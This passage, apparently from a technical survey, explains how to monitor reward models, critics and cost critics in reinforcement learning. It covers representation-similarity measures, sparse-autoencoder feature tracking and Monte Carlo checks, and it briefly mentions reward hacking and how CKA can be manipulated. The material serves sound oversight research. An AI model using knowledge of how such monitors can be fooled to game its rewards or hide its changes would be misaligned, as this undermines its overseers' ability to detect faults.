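A better baseline would train M3 twice from the same M2, with different seeds, and have all three models rank the same answers. Suppose each M3 reverses M2's order on 20% of pairs. If these reversals were only noise around near-ties, no pair would flip in more than half of all possible runs, and we would expect the two M3s to disagree on at least 20% of pairs. If they disagree on only 10%, they must have made the same reversal on (20 + 20 − 10) / 2 = 15% of pairs. Most of the change would then have come from something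 the runs shared, such as the training data. Those shared reversals are the best ones to send to human labellers, who can judge whether M2 or the two M3s had the right order.

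## Comparing internal representations across checkpoints

The comparisons so far have used a component's outputs. A reward model outputs one number per answer but computes thousands of others to produce it. Two checkpoints can therefore give matching scores on every anchor while computing them differently. That difference may matter later, on answers outside the anchor set.

A layer's activations are the numbers it computes for an input, one per neuron. To compare two checkpoints, researchers run the same inputs through both and record one layer's activations from each in a table, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. They then subtract each column's average, which gives table X for the earlier checkpoint and table Y for the later one. Subtracting X from Y would be misleading, because two neurons can swap places without affecting the outputs.

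### Three measures of similarity

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, avoid this problem by first comparing the inputs with each other. Within each checkpoint, they measure how alike the activations are for every pair of inputs, then check how well the two sets of similarities match. The result is linear centred kernel alignment, or CKA:

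CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖ )

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. CKA runs from 0 to 1. It stays the same if we reorder the neurons, rotate or reflect all the activations together, or multiply them all by the same number, but it changes if we stretch some directions more than others. Kornblith and colleagues argue that it should, since gradient descent is also sensitive to such stretching.

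Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is also unaffected by stretching, which makes some sense because the next layer could undo it. CCA finds a weighted sum of neurons in each checkpoint so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. It then finds a second pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first, and so on, and averages the correlations. But CCA needs more inputs than neurons. With fewer, the weights can usually be chosen to make every pair correlate perfectly, so the average correlation is 1 however different the checkpoints are. A layer in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 4,096 neurons, so an anchor set of a few hundred answers would be far too small.

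Procrustes distance rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible and measures what is left over:

distance = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖YᵀX‖₊

The last term, ‖·‖₊, is the sum of the table's singular values, which measure how much it stretches space in different directions. If we scale both sets of activations to size 1, the distance ranges from 0 to 2.

### A reward model with two features

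In most reward models, the score is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations, or features: r = w · φ. Suppose a model has two features and scores three answers. The table gives each answer's features and score at an original checkpoint and at three possible later checkpoints.

| | Original | Rotated | Weights reversed | Second feature lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | (1, 3) | (−3, 1) | (−1, −3) | (1, 3) |
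| Answer A | (2, 0), scores 2 | (0, 2), scores 2 | (2, 0), scores −2 | (2, 0), scores 2 |
| Answer B | (0, 1), scores 3 | (−1, 0), scores 3 | (0, 1), scores −3 | (0, 0), scores 0 |
| Answer C | (−2, −1), scores −5 | (1, −2), scores −5 | (−2, −1), scores 5 | (−2, 0), scores −2 |
| CKA with original | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.975 |

The rotated checkpoint gives every answer the same score as before, because the weights rotated with the features. CKA is correctly 1. A direct comparison would suggest that everything had changed, because each answer's features are at right angles to the old ones.

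CKA is also 1 when the output weights are reversed, because the features haven't changed. But every preference is now inverted, and a policy trained on this checkpoint would write answer C. Applying CKA to the scores wouldn't reveal the reversal, because for a single column of numbers CKA equals the squared correlation, which is 1 for perfect opposites. Interpreting feature similarity therefore also requires comparing the output layer's scores with a measure that keeps the sign, such as Kendall's tau or the EPIC distance.

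Losing the second feature reverses the order of A and B, but CKA barely changes. The first feature varies more, so it dominates the calculation, even though the output layer gives the second feature three times the weight. The Procrustes distance is 0.16 out of 2, a somewhat stronger signal.

Kalb and Beyerer (2022), in *Causes of Catastrophic Forgetting in Class-Incremental Semantic Segmentation*, found a case where most of the damage was near the output. They trained networks to label the objects in a picture, first with 15 kinds of object and then with 5 more. Networks trained with two methods that protect important weights scored only about 30% on the old classes, compared with 56% for a network trained on everything at once. Kalb and Beyerer then fed the later network's internal activations into the remaining layers of the earlier one. When the activations came from the layers that extract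 features, this hybrid kept about 90% of the earlier network's accuracy. The later network still had the features for the old objects, but its final layers assigned them to the wrong classes.

A developer could do the same with a reward model by applying the old weights to the new features. In the checkpoint with reversed weights, this recovers the original scores, which shows that the fault is in the output layer. In the rotated checkpoint, the old weights give scores of 6, −1 and −5. This is a false alarm, so the developer would have to undo the rotation before applying the old weights. Kalb and Beyerer skipped that step because their two networks were already closely aligned.

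Language models can also change their behaviour when CKA shows little change in their representations. In *PRISM* (2026), a model scored clearly higher on benchmarks after reinforcement learning, but its internal representations before and after were nearly identical by CKA. Almost all the representational change had come from an earlier stage of training.

### Moderate drift gave better reward models

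*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of drift in reward models during weak-to-strong training, in which a small model labels the data for a larger one. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model learned from half of HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences, and labelled the other half for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The researchers then tested the larger model on HelpSteer3 and on two other helpfulness datasets that it hadn't trained on.

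The ANCHOR method adds a penalty to the training loss equal to λ times the average squared difference between the reward model's final-layer activations and those of a frozen copy of the base model. Drift from the base model, measured by CKA and CCA, was concentrated in the middle and final layers, and the penalty generally reduced it. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each model ranked correctly.

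| Penalty | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7 | 54.4 | 68.7 |
| Weak (λ = 0.0001) | 77.6 | 61.2 | 71.8 |
| Strong (λ = 0.01) | 76.6 | 58.2 | 70.2 |

The strong penalty kept the features closest to the base model, but the weak penalty gave better accuracy on all three collections. With no penalty, the features moved furthest and accuracy was lowest. Distance from the base model is therefore a poor measure of a checkpoint's quality, since accuracy was lower when the features moved either less or more than they did under the weak penalty. The weak penalty was the smallest nonzero penalty tested, so the best amount of drift may be larger than it allowed.

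The pattern didn't hold on Anthropic Helpful when the researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen models. Accuracy fell from 59.4% with no penalty to 56.8% with the weak one and 54.3% with the strong one. They also say they haven't shown that drift is the only cause of poor transfer, because the collections differ in their prompts, answers and labelling rules. They compared trained models with the base model, which doesn't show when in training the useful or harmful drift occurred.

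They also ran a linear probe, which keeps the features fixed and fits a new output layer to human labels. On the three collections, probes trained on features from the weakly penalised model were 4.1, 4.9 and 0.9 percentage points more accurate than probes trained on features from the model with no penalty. A probe tests what the features contain, regardless of how the current output layer uses them. In the reversed-weights example, a probe could recover the correct order from the features, so an accurate probe alongside an inaccurate reward model suggests that the fault is in the output layer.

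Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, found a similar drawback to limiting changes in features. They trained image classifiers on a series of tasks, mixing in stored examples from earlier ones, and ran a fixed set of images from the first task through every checkpoint. Penalising drift on those images kept accuracy on the first task about the same but made the network worse at learning new tasks. In a second type of network, which learned 18 tasks, accuracy on almost every earlier task stayed at 95% or higher even though activations drifted so much that their correlation between the most distant checkpoints fell to 0.59.

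### Why cosine similarity missed failing critics

A critic's value estimate is also usually a weighted sum of features, Q(s, a) = w · φ(s, a). *DR3* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) studied critics trained on a fixed set of recorded data, which often get worse if training goes on too long. It compared the features of each state and action with those of the next state and action within one network, rather than comparing checkpoints.

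The dot product of the two feature vectors kept rising during training, even when the critic's average prediction had levelled off. Cosine similarity, which is the dot product divided by the product of the vectors' lengths, did not track performance. It was close to 1 in the Atari games tested. For a simulated hopping robot, it fell during training while performance swung up and down.

A critic with one weight shows why feature length matters. Suppose the current state has a feature of 1, the next state has a feature of 0.5, and γ is 0.9. An update that raises the current estimate by 0.1 also raises its target by 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.045, so the gap between them narrows. If the next state's feature is 1.2, the target rises by 0.108 and the gap widens with every update. The cosine similarity is 1 in both cases because it ignores length. Kumar and colleagues prove more generally that a linear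 critic won't converge if the dot products between consecutive features add up to at least 1/γ times the sum of the current features' squared lengths.

For the output weights, this dot product is the gradient overlap that determines churn, here between an estimate and its own target.

DR3 adds a penalty on these dot products. In one of the large AntMaze tasks, a critic-based method scored 28.0 after two million updates with the penalty, compared with 3.3 without it. This suggests that the dot products affect performance and aren't just a symptom of long training.

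CKA also ignores the overall scale of the features. If every feature doubles and every output weight halves, the critic's values and CKA stay the same, but the dot products between features quadruple. A monitor for critics should therefore record the size of the features as well as their similarity.

### How reliable are the measures?

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested whether the measures respond to changes that matter and not to others. Their baseline was the distance between two copies of BERT, an early language model, trained with different random seeds. They then deleted directions of variation from one copy's last layer, starting with the smallest, until the distance from the intact layer exceeded the baseline. They used a probe to measure how well the remaining activations could separate positive from negative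 sentences, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Measure | Share of directions deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then (80% at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

By the time CKA detected the change, the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. Projection-weighted CCA, which gives more weight to directions that account for more of the activations, was the most sensitive measure but varied strongly with the random seed. It put the seventh layers of two copies further apart than the seventh layer and any other layer in the same copy. CKA did well on that test, and Procrustes distance fell between the two.

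Ding and colleagues then tested how well each measure predicted differences in what networks could do, over a much larger set of comparisons. Procrustes distance did consistently well. But in one group of comparisons, on accuracy with unfamiliar kinds of data, no measure did significantly better than chance. This is worrying for reward models, because training pushes the policy towards unfamiliar answers.

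A single input can also distort the comparison. Suppose a layer has two neurons and the anchor set has 1,000 answers. The first neuron is 1 for half of the answers and −1 for the rest. The second is always 0, and the output layer ignores it. At the next checkpoint, the second neuron rises to 100 for one answer. No score changes, but CKA falls from 1 to 0.10 and the Procrustes distance rises from 0 to 1.39. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) describes similar results for real networks. Moving one input's representation can bring CKA close to zero, and a network can be altered to produce a chosen CKA value, in both cases with almost no effect on what the network does. Recomputing CKA without the most extreme anchors would take little compute and would help detect accidents of this kind, though not deliberate manipulation.

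CKA values are also hard to interpret. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) points out that they have no intuitive meaning and can disagree with tests that join parts of two networks, like those Kalb and Beyerer used. A drop to 0.9 means little without a baseline, such as the CKA between two training runs with different seeds.

Another option is to compare drift on two kinds of input. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) divides a policy's CKA distance from its base model on 300 harmful prompts by the same distance on 300 harmless ones. A ratio above 1 suggests that training changed how the policy handles harmful requests in particular, beyond a general change of format. For a reward model, the two groups could be answers with dangerous medical advice and ordinary answers. The ratio would help show which group's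 features had moved more, but the reversed-weights problem would remain.

### Following individual features

CKA compresses a whole layer into one number, which can't show what changed. A sparse autoencoder gives more detail. This second network learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions, and people can often work out what an entry represents by reading the text that activates it. But if researchers train a separate autoencoder for each checkpoint, the entries come out in an arbitrary order, so entry 500 in one dictionary doesn't correspond to entry 500 in the next.

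Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, solve this by training one autoencoder per layer on activations from every checkpoint together and then freezing it. The drift of feature f is the change in its average activation from the base model to the last checkpoint, T:

Δ_f = ā_f(T) − ā_f(0)

They applied the method to a policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with reinforcement learning to solve maths problems. Over 13 checkpoints, most of the drift occurred in about ten features. The largest drift in any feature was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27, near the output. The features that grew stronger mostly represented arithmetic symbols, formatting and breaks between steps. One of the features that weakened represented the objects and units in the problem.

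To test whether these features affected behaviour, Du and colleagues added the strengthened ones to the base model's activations without further training. The share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, about the same as the trained model's 17.5%. Accuracy regardless of format changed much less, so most of the apparent progress was in formatting. CKA alone could not have shown this. A longer run of 2,000 steps improved the reasoning somewhat, raising accuracy regardless of format from 30.0% to 40.8%.

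The same method could be useful for a reward model, because the score is a weighted sum. If the autoencoder reads the last hidden layer, feature f contributes

ā_f(t) × (w_t · d_f)

to the average score at checkpoint t, apart from a fixed scaling, where d_f is the feature's direction and w_t the output weights at that checkpoint. Suppose a feature for confident wording has an average activation of 0.5 at two checkpoints, but w · d changes from 2 to −2. Its contribution goes from 1 to −1, so the calculation would catch reversed weights. It would still miss anything that the dictionary fails to capture, and an average can hide a feature that rises on some answers and falls on others.

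### Does the objective leave a mark?

If different objectives produced recognisably different features, a developer could look for a change of objective in the features themselves. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (Halvagal, Lee and Chung, 2026) provides some evidence on whether they do. The researchers trained two agents with the same architecture to find a goal in a maze. One used DQN, which learns the values of actions, and the other used PPO, which trains a policy directly, alongside a critic.

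DQN and PPO both solved the maze, but their features grouped the squares differently. DQN had similar features for squares in equivalent positions relative to the goal, such as mirror images, while PPO had similar features for squares with the same best action. SARSA, which learns values as DQN does but collects data as PPO does, showed DQN's pattern. This suggests that the difference came from what the agents were learning to predict, not how they collected data. The patterns also appeared before performance peaked, so they might work as an early signal.

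PPO's policy and critic shared most of their layers, and the shared features mainly suited the policy. The critic's value estimates were less accurate than DQN's. When a critic shares layers with a policy, drift in those layers may reflect the policy more than the critic's objective.

*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) looks for signs of reward hacking in the updates to a policy's weights. Reward hacking means getting a high reward by exploiting a flaw in how it is calculated. The main direction of the updates had a CCA similarity of about 0.8 between checkpoints 20 and 80 in a run without hacking, and about 0.2 lower in a run with hacking. Lower similarity is a promising warning sign, but it measures how a policy responds to a reward, and a reward model could change without showing the same pattern.

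All the agents in Halvagal and colleagues' experiment had the same goal, so differences between their features reflected how they learned rather than different rewards. If the goal moved to another part of the maze, an agent that learns values would probably regroup the squares around the new goal, and CKA might well fall. If the reward at the goal instead became a penalty of the same size, every value would change sign under a fixed policy, but squares with equal values would still have equal values. The features could then group the squares exactly as before, with only the output weights reversed.

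## Checking a critic against the returns a policy really gets

Researchers compare a critic's predictions with real returns to find out whether the predictions are right, because the critic's scores and features can show only that it has changed. They put the agent in a chosen state, run the current policy to the end many times, and average the returns to get the state's Monte Carlo value. If the coin-tossing agent averages 0.17 over many runs from square 1 of the corridor, a critic's prediction of 0.30 for that square is too high by 0.13.

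The Double DQN and TD3 papers made it standard to compare a critic's predictions with the returns its policy actually gets. Both found that earlier critics predicted higher returns than their policies received, because choosing the highest of several noisy estimates favours those that are too high.

The check suits language models well. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) point out in *VinePPO* that a researcher can return to any point in an answer by feeding the partial text back to the model. On a maths problem, the return is usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the value of a partial answer is the chance that the model finishes it correctly.

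### How many runs are enough?

If the chance of success is θ, the average of n independent runs has a standard error of

√( θ(1 − θ) / n )

At a true value of 0.5, the standard error is about 0.11 for 20 runs and 0.03 for 256. The error is largest at 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 and 1, where every run ends the same way.

Because of this noise, even a perfect critic would appear to have some error. At a true value of 0.5, its prediction would be within 0.05 of a 256-run average only about 88% of the time, and its mean absolute error against 20-run averages would be about 0.09.

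### Bias, error and ranking

Suppose a model is solving an easy problem and a hard one, and has three possible next steps on each. The table gives the true value of each step and the values two critics predict for it.

| | True values | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 |
| Hard problem | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 |
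| Bias (average error) | | 0 | +0.10 |
| Mean absolute error | | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Explained variance | | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Best step identified | | by guessing | always |

Explained variance is a common measure of a critic's quality. It is 1 minus the ratio of the critic's sum of squared errors to the sum of squared differences between the true values and their mean. A perfect critic has an explained variance of 1.

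Critic A scores better on the first three measures, but its values reflect only how hard each problem is, so they can't help a policy choose between steps. Critic B's values could help, because they are all too high by the same amount, which doesn't change how the steps rank.

### Near-chance ranking in a well-trained critic

Kazemnejad and colleagues carried out the first detailed check of this kind on language-model reasoning. They used PPO to train DeepSeekMath, a 7-billion-parameter model, on competition maths problems. They then split its answers into reasoning steps and ran the policy 256 times from each step.

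At first, few of the critic's predictions were within 0.05 of the measured value, but by the end of training 65% were. The critic often gave high values to steps from which the model nearly always failed, and low values to steps from which it nearly always succeeded.

For comparison, averages of just nine runs were within 0.05 of the measured value 70% to 90% of the time. This suggests that most of the steps had values close to 0 or 1, because at a value of 0.5 a nine-run average can't be that close. The nearest possible results are 4/9 and 5/9. Many of the 65% that a critic got right could therefore have come just from recognising problems that the model almost always solved or almost always failed.

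The critic did worse on the ranking test. Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled five next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic gave its highest value to the best one. Guessing would be right one time in five, and for most of training the critic did little better. The nine-run averages usually identified the best step, so the differences between steps were large enough to detect.

This critic was well trained by the usual standard, with an explained variance between 0.7 and 0.9 across tasks. Critic A in the table shows how both findings can be true. Most of the variation in value may be between problems, and a critic can account for that variation without distinguishing the steps within a problem.

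The critic's errors also grew as an answer went on. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that the critic had memorised typical openings, which resemble its training data, and could not generalise to the more varied steps that follow.

To see how much the critic's errors mattered, they replaced its estimates with the average return from nine runs and left the rest of PPO unchanged. Each training step took up to twice as long for the 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long for the 1.1-billion-parameter one. Even so, the larger model reached PPO's best accuracy in about two-thirds of the time PPO took, and the smaller one in about a third. Because only the value estimates differed, this is good evidence that the critic's errors were holding the policy back.

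### Collapse to the group average

Many recent training methods have no critic. They have the model write several answers to the same problem and use the average reward of those answers as the value of every step in them. A critic is worth training only if it estimates value better than this average does.

In *Hista and Numca*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) built the State Value Estimation Benchmark to compare value estimates with the returns a policy gets. They froze a policy, had it answer a set of problems, and picked random points in its answers. They ran the policy 20 times from each point to get a reference value. A method's score is its mean absolute error against these reference values. They kept only problems that the policy solved between 10% and 80% of the time, so a method gains little by recognising hopeless or trivial problems.

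One part of the benchmark has about 5,000 states from 1,000 maths problems. A PPO critic with 1.5 billion parameters had an error of 0.161 on data it hadn't seen, compared with 0.164 for the group average. On science questions the critic did slightly worse, with an error of 0.220 compared with 0.215. The 20-run references are noisy, which inflates all these errors, but the references were the same for both methods.

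The critic's predictions within each group were also nearly the same. When Chen and colleagues subtracted the group average from each prediction, the differences clustered tightly around zero. They found this collapse in all five fields they tested, including programming and general knowledge.

They also tested a 3-billion-parameter policy. This time the critic had already trained on the answers used in the test, which should have helped it. The table gives the errors in three of the fields.

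| Estimate | Maths with numerical steps | Science | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group average | 0.175 | 0.215 | 0.157 |
| PPO critic | 0.159 | 0.198 | 0.144 |
| Hista | 0.142 | 0.173 | 0.119 |
| One run from the state | 0.223 | 0.272 | 0.162 |
| Two runs | 0.133 | 0.188 | 0.113 |
| Three runs | 0.111 | 0.134 | 0.083 |

In each of these fields, averaging two runs from a state gave a better estimate of its value than the trained critic did. Chen and colleagues' method, Hista, also gave better estimates than the critic, without any new runs. It finds the partial answers whose internal activations are most similar to those of the current one and averages their final rewards. The existing answers therefore contained information about individual steps that the critic had not learned.

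A likely reason is that every step in an answer has the same training target, the final reward. The best fit to unlimited data would still be the true value of each step, but with limited data a critic learns the difficulty of the problem much more easily than the effect of any one step. Chen and colleagues trained their critics on answers from a frozen policy, so their results don't show how quickly a critic collapses in a normal PPO run.

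A collapsed critic can do well on many other checks even though it carries almost no information about which step is better. If the policy's success rate on each problem stays the same, the critic's outputs can also stay the same, with no drift and hardly any churn. Its average bias can be close to zero.

### The direction of each change

*TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a critic's value moves in the same direction as the measured chance of success as an answer goes on. In one answer, the model wrote a correct step and then wrongly claimed that x = 0 was the only solution. The measured chance of success fell by 0.992, but the critic's value rose by 0.036.

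To find out how common such errors were, Wang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with PPO and examined five checkpoints. At each one, the policy wrote eight answers to each of the same 64 problems. They measured the value at nine points in every answer, using 128 runs per point, and compared the change in measured value between neighbouring points with the change in the critic's value. The critic's value moved in the right direction 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91% at the last, compared with 50% for guessing.

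Many of the measured changes were small, and noise in their signs would pull even a good critic's score towards 50%. But the fall below 50% is unlikely to be pure chance. The last figure comes from 1,991 changes, which would give a standard error of about 1.1 points if they were independent, although changes within one answer are not. The fall doesn't show that the critic got worse on any particular state, because each checkpoint's policy generated its own answers.

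TPPO (Tracking-Value PPO) changes what the critic outputs. The method starts from Bayes' rule, which gives the effect of each new token on the chance of success V:

log-odds of V after = log-odds of V before + log [ P(token | success) / P(token | failure) ]

If V is 0.5, the odds of success are 1 to 1. A token that is twice as likely in successful answers as in failed ones raises the odds to 2 to 1 and V to 0.67. If the next token is four times as likely in failed answers, the odds fall to 1 to 2 and V falls to 0.33.

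A standard critic predicts each value separately. TPPO's critic outputs one number f for each position, and adds them up to get the log-odds:

V_t = σ( f(s₁) + f(s₂) + … + f(s_t) )

It trains on the same final rewards as an ordinary critic and needs no extra runs. The individual numbers are not guaranteed to match the true ratios in Bayes' rule.

With a fixed policy, this critic got the direction of change right 52.71% of the time, compared with 50.70% for a standard critic trained with the same loss. That is an improvement, but it was still wrong almost half the time. Counting only changes larger than their standard error, the figures were 53.94% and 51.14%. In full training runs, TPPO led PPO by 3.9 to 6.8 points at the last four checkpoints.

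The policies improved much more than one would expect from these figures. The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 45.9% on seven maths tests after training with TPPO, compared with 37.5% with PPO. Part of the gain may come from more accurate values overall, since TPPO's absolute error was lower at every position tested.

Wang and colleagues also report a gain of 15 to 20 points in how often the advantage, here the final reward minus the critic's value, had the right sign. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because TPPO's values always lie between 0 and 1. The advantage is therefore positive at every step of a correct answer and negative at every step of a wrong one, whatever the critic has learned.

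### Critics that know how hard a problem is

A critic that captures only difficulty can still be useful. In *S3AC*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained critics for models with up to 397 billion parameters. They first trained each critic on answers from policies of different strengths, because the initial policy produced few correct long answers. For the 35-billion-parameter model, 5.0% of the initial policy's answers longer than 24,000 tokens were correct, compared with 61.8% late in training.

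When that model and its critic were both frozen, the critic's value at the start of each problem tracked the average return from independent runs. This helps when the policy writes only one answer per problem, so there is no group of answers to average. In that setting, S3AC averaged 80.9 on seven benchmarks, compared with 70.4 for the better of two methods without a critic. S3AC also used the critic to select problems of medium difficulty, which may account for some of the gain.

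There is less evidence that the critic could tell good steps from bad ones. At 397 billion parameters, S3AC scored 87.3 and a group-average method scored 85.1. The group average already reflects difficulty, so the critic may have added some information about steps. Shen and colleagues' direct evidence is a few examples, such as an answer whose value rises as it identifies the right term.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a contrary example, in which a PPO critic's value did not fall at the mistake that later led to a contradiction. Measuring Monte Carlo values throughout a large sample of answers would show whether either critic matches the returns its policy really gets.

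### When the check is possible

Measuring the value of one state requires returning to it many times. This is easy with text, but many standard simulators restart only from the beginning, and nobody can put a real robot and its surroundings back exactly as they were. Without resets, researchers can still compare each prediction with the single return that followed it. The average gap over many states shows whether the critic is biased, but not how accurate it is at any one state or whether it ranks the next steps correctly.

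The computation required is another obstacle. Wang and colleagues needed about 5.9 million runs to check two critics at five checkpoints. For agents that act over many steps, checking even one state can take hours. *ProAct* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter model took 3 to 6 seconds to choose each action. At 4 seconds per action, 100 runs of 50 actions each would take over five hours if done one after another.

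*ProAct* estimates values with a policy that acts at random because this takes much less compute than running the policy in training. The estimates are therefore the random policy's values, which can be far from those of the policy in training.

Reference values also go out of date as the policy changes, so each checkpoint needs new runs with its own policy. As with any anchor set, it helps to start these runs from the same states every time and to add some states the policy has visited recently.

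The Monte Carlo check also can't detect errors in the reward, because the returns are computed from that reward. If a reward model scores long answers too highly, a critic that predicts those scores perfectly will pass the check and still overestimate the value of long answers.

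## Cost critics that underestimate danger

Real returns can also show that a cost critic has underestimated danger. In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent maximises its expected return J(π) while keeping its expected discounted cost J_C(π) at or below a limit d. Because d is fixed, a cost estimate that is slightly too low can make an unsafe policy look acceptable.

### How an underestimate reaches the policy

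A Lagrangian method, which is a kind of primal-dual method, turns the limit into a price. It trains the policy to maximise

J(π) − λ ( J_C(π) − d )

and adjusts the price λ, known as the multiplier, after each round:

λ ← max( 0, λ + α ( J_C(π) − d ) )

where α is a step size. In the corridor with the wet floor, going down from square 1 has a return of 0.81 and a cost of 1, and the limit is 0.5. Suppose the agent goes down 70% of the time. Its true cost is 0.7, so λ should rise. If the cost critic puts the crossing at 0.6, the estimated cost is 0.42 and λ falls. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that even a small error has this effect if it puts the estimate on the wrong side of the limit.

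Some versions avoid part of the problem by using the policy's measured cost to set the multiplier, λ. One is the PID Lagrangian method, which Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) introduced in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*. With a correct critic, the agent stops preferring the crossing when λ reaches 0.81. With the faulty critic, λ has to reach 1.35, and it will, because the measured cost stays over the limit until then. This works when the critic is too low by the same proportion everywhere, but no single value of λ can correct a critic that is right about most dangers and wrong about a few.

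A trust-region method predicts the cost of each update before making it. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (CPO), accept a new policy only if it stays close to the current one, π_k, and satisfies

J_C(π_k) + E[ A_C(s, a) ] / (1 − γ) ≤ d

Here A_C is the cost advantage, which is how much more an action costs than the current policy's average from the same state. Suppose the limit is 25, the current cost is 22, and an update would actually add 5. If the critic predicts an increase of only 2, the update passes with a predicted cost of 24, and the agent's actual cost rises to 27.

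Achiam and colleagues prove that the cost after an update can exceed the limit by at most

√(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²

where δ is the largest KL divergence allowed between the two policies and ε is the new policy's largest average cost advantage in any state. With δ at 0.01, γ at 0.99 and ε at only 0.01, this comes to 14. The proof also assumes exact cost advantages, so it doesn't cover a critic's errors.

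*TRC* (2023) writes J_C(π_k) as the average cost value of the starting states. If the same critic estimates both terms of the constraint, an error that is equal in every state cancels out. Underestimates are harmful when they are concentrated in risky states, and training tends to concentrate them there.

### Why the estimates come out too low

Suppose two actions each have a true cost of 10, and the critic's estimate for each is too high or too low by 2, with equal chances. Neither estimate is biased. The agent picks the action that looks cheaper. Both estimates are 12 a quarter of the time, and in the other three cases at least one is 8. The expected cost of the chosen action is therefore

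(12 + 8 + 8 + 8) / 4 = 9

according to the critic, when the true cost is 10. With five such actions, the critic's figure falls to about 8.1.

Suppose a cost critic's estimate for each action is equally likely to be 2 too high or 2 too low, independently of its other estimates. If two actions have true costs of 10 and 13, the critic estimates them at 12 and 11 a quarter of the time. The agent then picks the more dangerous action, whose estimated cost is 11 and true cost is 13. It rarely picks an action whose cost is overestimated, so minimising cost draws the policy towards the largest underestimates, particularly where the reward is also high.

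Actor-critic methods have a similar effect without computing this minimum explicitly. Gao and colleagues explain that a policy over its cost limit moves towards actions with lower estimated costs, whether or not the estimates are right.

Bootstrapping, in which the critic learns from its own predictions, spreads the error to earlier states. If γ is 0.9 and the critic's estimate for the last decision is too low by 1, the targets for the decision before it are too low by 0.9. If choosing between two noisy estimates there adds another 1, the total error is 1.9. One decision further back, the error is 2.71, and over a long run it approaches 10. With γ at 0.99, it approaches 100. Real errors need not grow this much, because the agent also observes real costs when it visits a dangerous state, although it has to incur those costs before it can learn from them.

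Underestimating cost is the opposite of the overestimation that Double DQN and TD3 corrected in reward critics. A reward critic whose estimates are all too high can still rank actions correctly. So can a cost critic whose estimates are all too low, but it can also make a policy that exceeds the cost limit appear to meet it.

### MICE and its memory of unsafe states

Gao and colleagues trained agents with CPO and with PID Lagrangian, and compared the cost critic's estimates with the average discounted cost of 1,000 episodes under the current policy. The critics in both methods consistently underestimated cost during training, across a range of environments.

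Their remedy, MICE (Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation), raises the estimates near places where the agent recently got into trouble. It stores the unsafe states that the previous policy visited, in a compressed form. For each new state, it finds the ten nearest stored states and gives each a similarity of

K = ξ / (distance² + ξ), with ξ = 0.001

A stored state identical to the current one has a similarity of 1, and one at a distance of 0.1 has a similarity of 0.09. The square root of the total, after rescaling, is the intrinsic cost c_I. The critic then learns from the target

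c + β c_I + γ Q_C(s′, a′)

where c is the real cost and β sets the strength of the addition. To avoid making the agent too timid, MICE adjusts β after each update:

β ← max( 0, γⁿ ( β − α e / c_I ) )

Here e is the critic's estimate minus the discounted cost on recent runs, α is the step size and n is the number of updates so far. With β = 1, α = 0.1 and c_I = 0.5, the inner bracket rises to 1.4 if the critic's estimate is too low by 2, and falls to 0.6 if it is too high by 2.

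The factor γⁿ shrinks the addition with each update. With γ at 0.99, the factor is below 1% after 460 updates. Because the addition shrinks, Gao and colleagues can prove that the estimates converge to the true costs, although their proof assumes that the values are stored in a table and that every state is visited an unlimited number of times. The shrinking also means that MICE offers little protection against an underestimate that develops late in training.

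Gao and colleagues tested MICE on four navigation tasks and four running robots with a speed limit. They used six random seeds for each task, with 10 million steps per run and a cost limit of 25. On the running tasks, MICE's average cost stayed under the limit throughout training. On the navigation tasks, it broke the limit much less than the other methods. Its returns were similar to theirs or better, except where another method earned more by exceeding the limit. The critic's average error approached zero. The results are presented as curves averaged over seeds, which don't show whether every run stayed within the limit.

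They also replaced the intrinsic cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15. Returns fell, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. A critic therefore needs higher estimates in the right places, and raising all of them is not enough.

### Ensembles and the price of caution

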